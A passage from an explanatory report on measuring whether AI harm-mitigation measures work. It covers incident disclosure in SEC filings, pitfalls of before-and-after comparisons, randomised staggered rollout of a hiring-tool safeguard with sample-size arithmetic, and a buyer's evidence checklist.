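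The three named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so some of the improvement may have been specific to that test. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some test cases secret. A program that guesses gender more accurately does not necessarily do less harm, and Microsoft later withdrew the function.

### Incidents and what companies tell investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites *Actionable Auditing* as an example of disclosure that reduced a risk. It also cites US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The paper then examines how well companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cover harm from AI. These filings must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

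The study drew on 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk. Their labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare what a company involved had disclosed before the incident with what it disclosed in its next filing.

In half of these cases (950), the type of risk appeared in neither. Only 23 incidents (1%) led a company to revise its filing to mention the particular technology, product or harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver assistance, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Even these figures overstate disclosure, because a sentence as general as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count.

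The study tests what companies tell investors, not what they write in model cards. A company might warn its customers in detail about a fault but leave it out of its filings because the fault is too small to affect the share price. The comparison also omits companies that do not file with the SEC, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

Incident data like these could put an upper limit on how much harm use restrictions can prevent. For example, if 60% of incidents happened while customers were using a system as intended, restrictions on other uses could prevent at most 40%. The study does not provide this split because the researchers did not record whether each use was intended. The nearest category is "malicious actors and misuse", which accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%) but only 8% of those matched to filings.

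The share of incidents that restrictions could prevent may be higher or lower than 43%, because the misuse category leaves out well-meant misuse, such as drivers relying too much on Autopilot, and includes surveillance, which may be what the vendor sold the system for. In 1,706 of the misuse incidents, the researchers could not identify any organisation that had supplied or deployed the system, so we can't tell whose restriction failed. The databases also rely mainly on press coverage, and journalists may be more likely to report a deepfake fraud than a biased ranking of CVs.

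### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Allmendinger and colleagues also found that, among incidents involving discrimination or toxic content that demeaned a social group, the share with a risk type that companies never disclosed fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. They could not separate the effect of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, from those of ChatGPT's release, a US executive order on AI and new EU rules for large online platforms, which all came in the two years before that.

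A vendor has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose that employers rejected 10% of qualified applicants with career breaks before the vendor locked the "reject" button, and 5% afterwards. Something other than the lock may have caused some or all of the drop. Employers may have had more vacancies in the second period, or the vendor may have updated its model at the same time. Vendors also tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway.

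Comparing employers that chose to install the lock with those that did not is also unreliable, because the first group probably cared more about fairness from the start. Counting complaints can even make a good measure look harmful, because applicants may learn from a clear warning that they have grounds to complain.

### Introducing a measure in random order

A better design makes use of the fact that vendors often introduce changes gradually. The vendor lists all the employers that will get the lock and draws lots. Half of them get it in January and the rest in July. In the six months between, the late group shows what would have happened without it. Suppose that the rejection rate falls from 10% to 5% in the early group and from 10% to 8% in the late group:

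effect of the lock = (10 − 5) − (10 − 8) = 3 percentage points

The simple before-and-after comparison would have given 5 points. The same design works for an on-screen warning or a corrected model.

The vendor should randomly assign whole employers, not individual recruiters, to have the lock or go without it, because colleagues copy each other's habits. It should also publish in advance which outcome it will measure. Experienced recruiters who do not know which employers have the lock can reread a random sample of applications to decide who was qualified. The vendor should analyze employers in their assigned groups even if they find a way around the lock, because the measured effect should include evasion. For the same reason, it should count rejections that employers send from other software.

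Applicants to the same employer tend to have similar results, so the test needs more applicants than the earlier formula gives. The usual correction multiplies that number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of applicants from each employer and *r* measures how similar their results are. With 50 qualified applicants from each employer and an *r* of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. To detect the difference between 5% and 8%, the vendor would need about 2,090 applicants in each half, or 42 employers in each and 84 in total. A vendor with ten customers cannot run this test alone, but several vendors could run one together.

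The ethical objection to making some applicants wait for a safeguard is convincing when the danger is serious and the remedy is known to work. The vendor should then act everywhere at once. But often nobody knows whether the measure helps, and a lock that only annoys recruiters could make them skim every CV. Even then, the vendor should tell every customer about the career-break problem immediately, and randomise only the lock or the way the warning appears on screen.

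### A buyer's checklist

Few vendors will have evidence at all five levels. A buyer can reasonably accept "not tested" in answer to some of these requests, then offer a lower price, run its own test or limit how it uses the system.

| Measure | Evidence to ask for before signing |
|---|---|
| Warning labels | The test behind each warning, with its date, software version, number of people in each group and margin of error |
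| | Results from asking users like the buyer's own staff to explain the warning |
| | Records of how often users at other customers did what the warning advises |
| Training-data review | The representation and label ratios, and how the vendor checked the labels |
| | Error-rate gaps for the old and corrected models over several training runs |
| | The smallest gap that the test could have detected in the smallest group |
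| Use restrictions | Results of attempts to get around each technical limit |
| | The number of breaches the vendor found, by type, how it found them and what it did |
| | The right to inspect the buyer's own usage records and to give them to an independent auditor |
| All three | A comparison of harm with and without the measure, and the name of whoever carried it out and paid for it |
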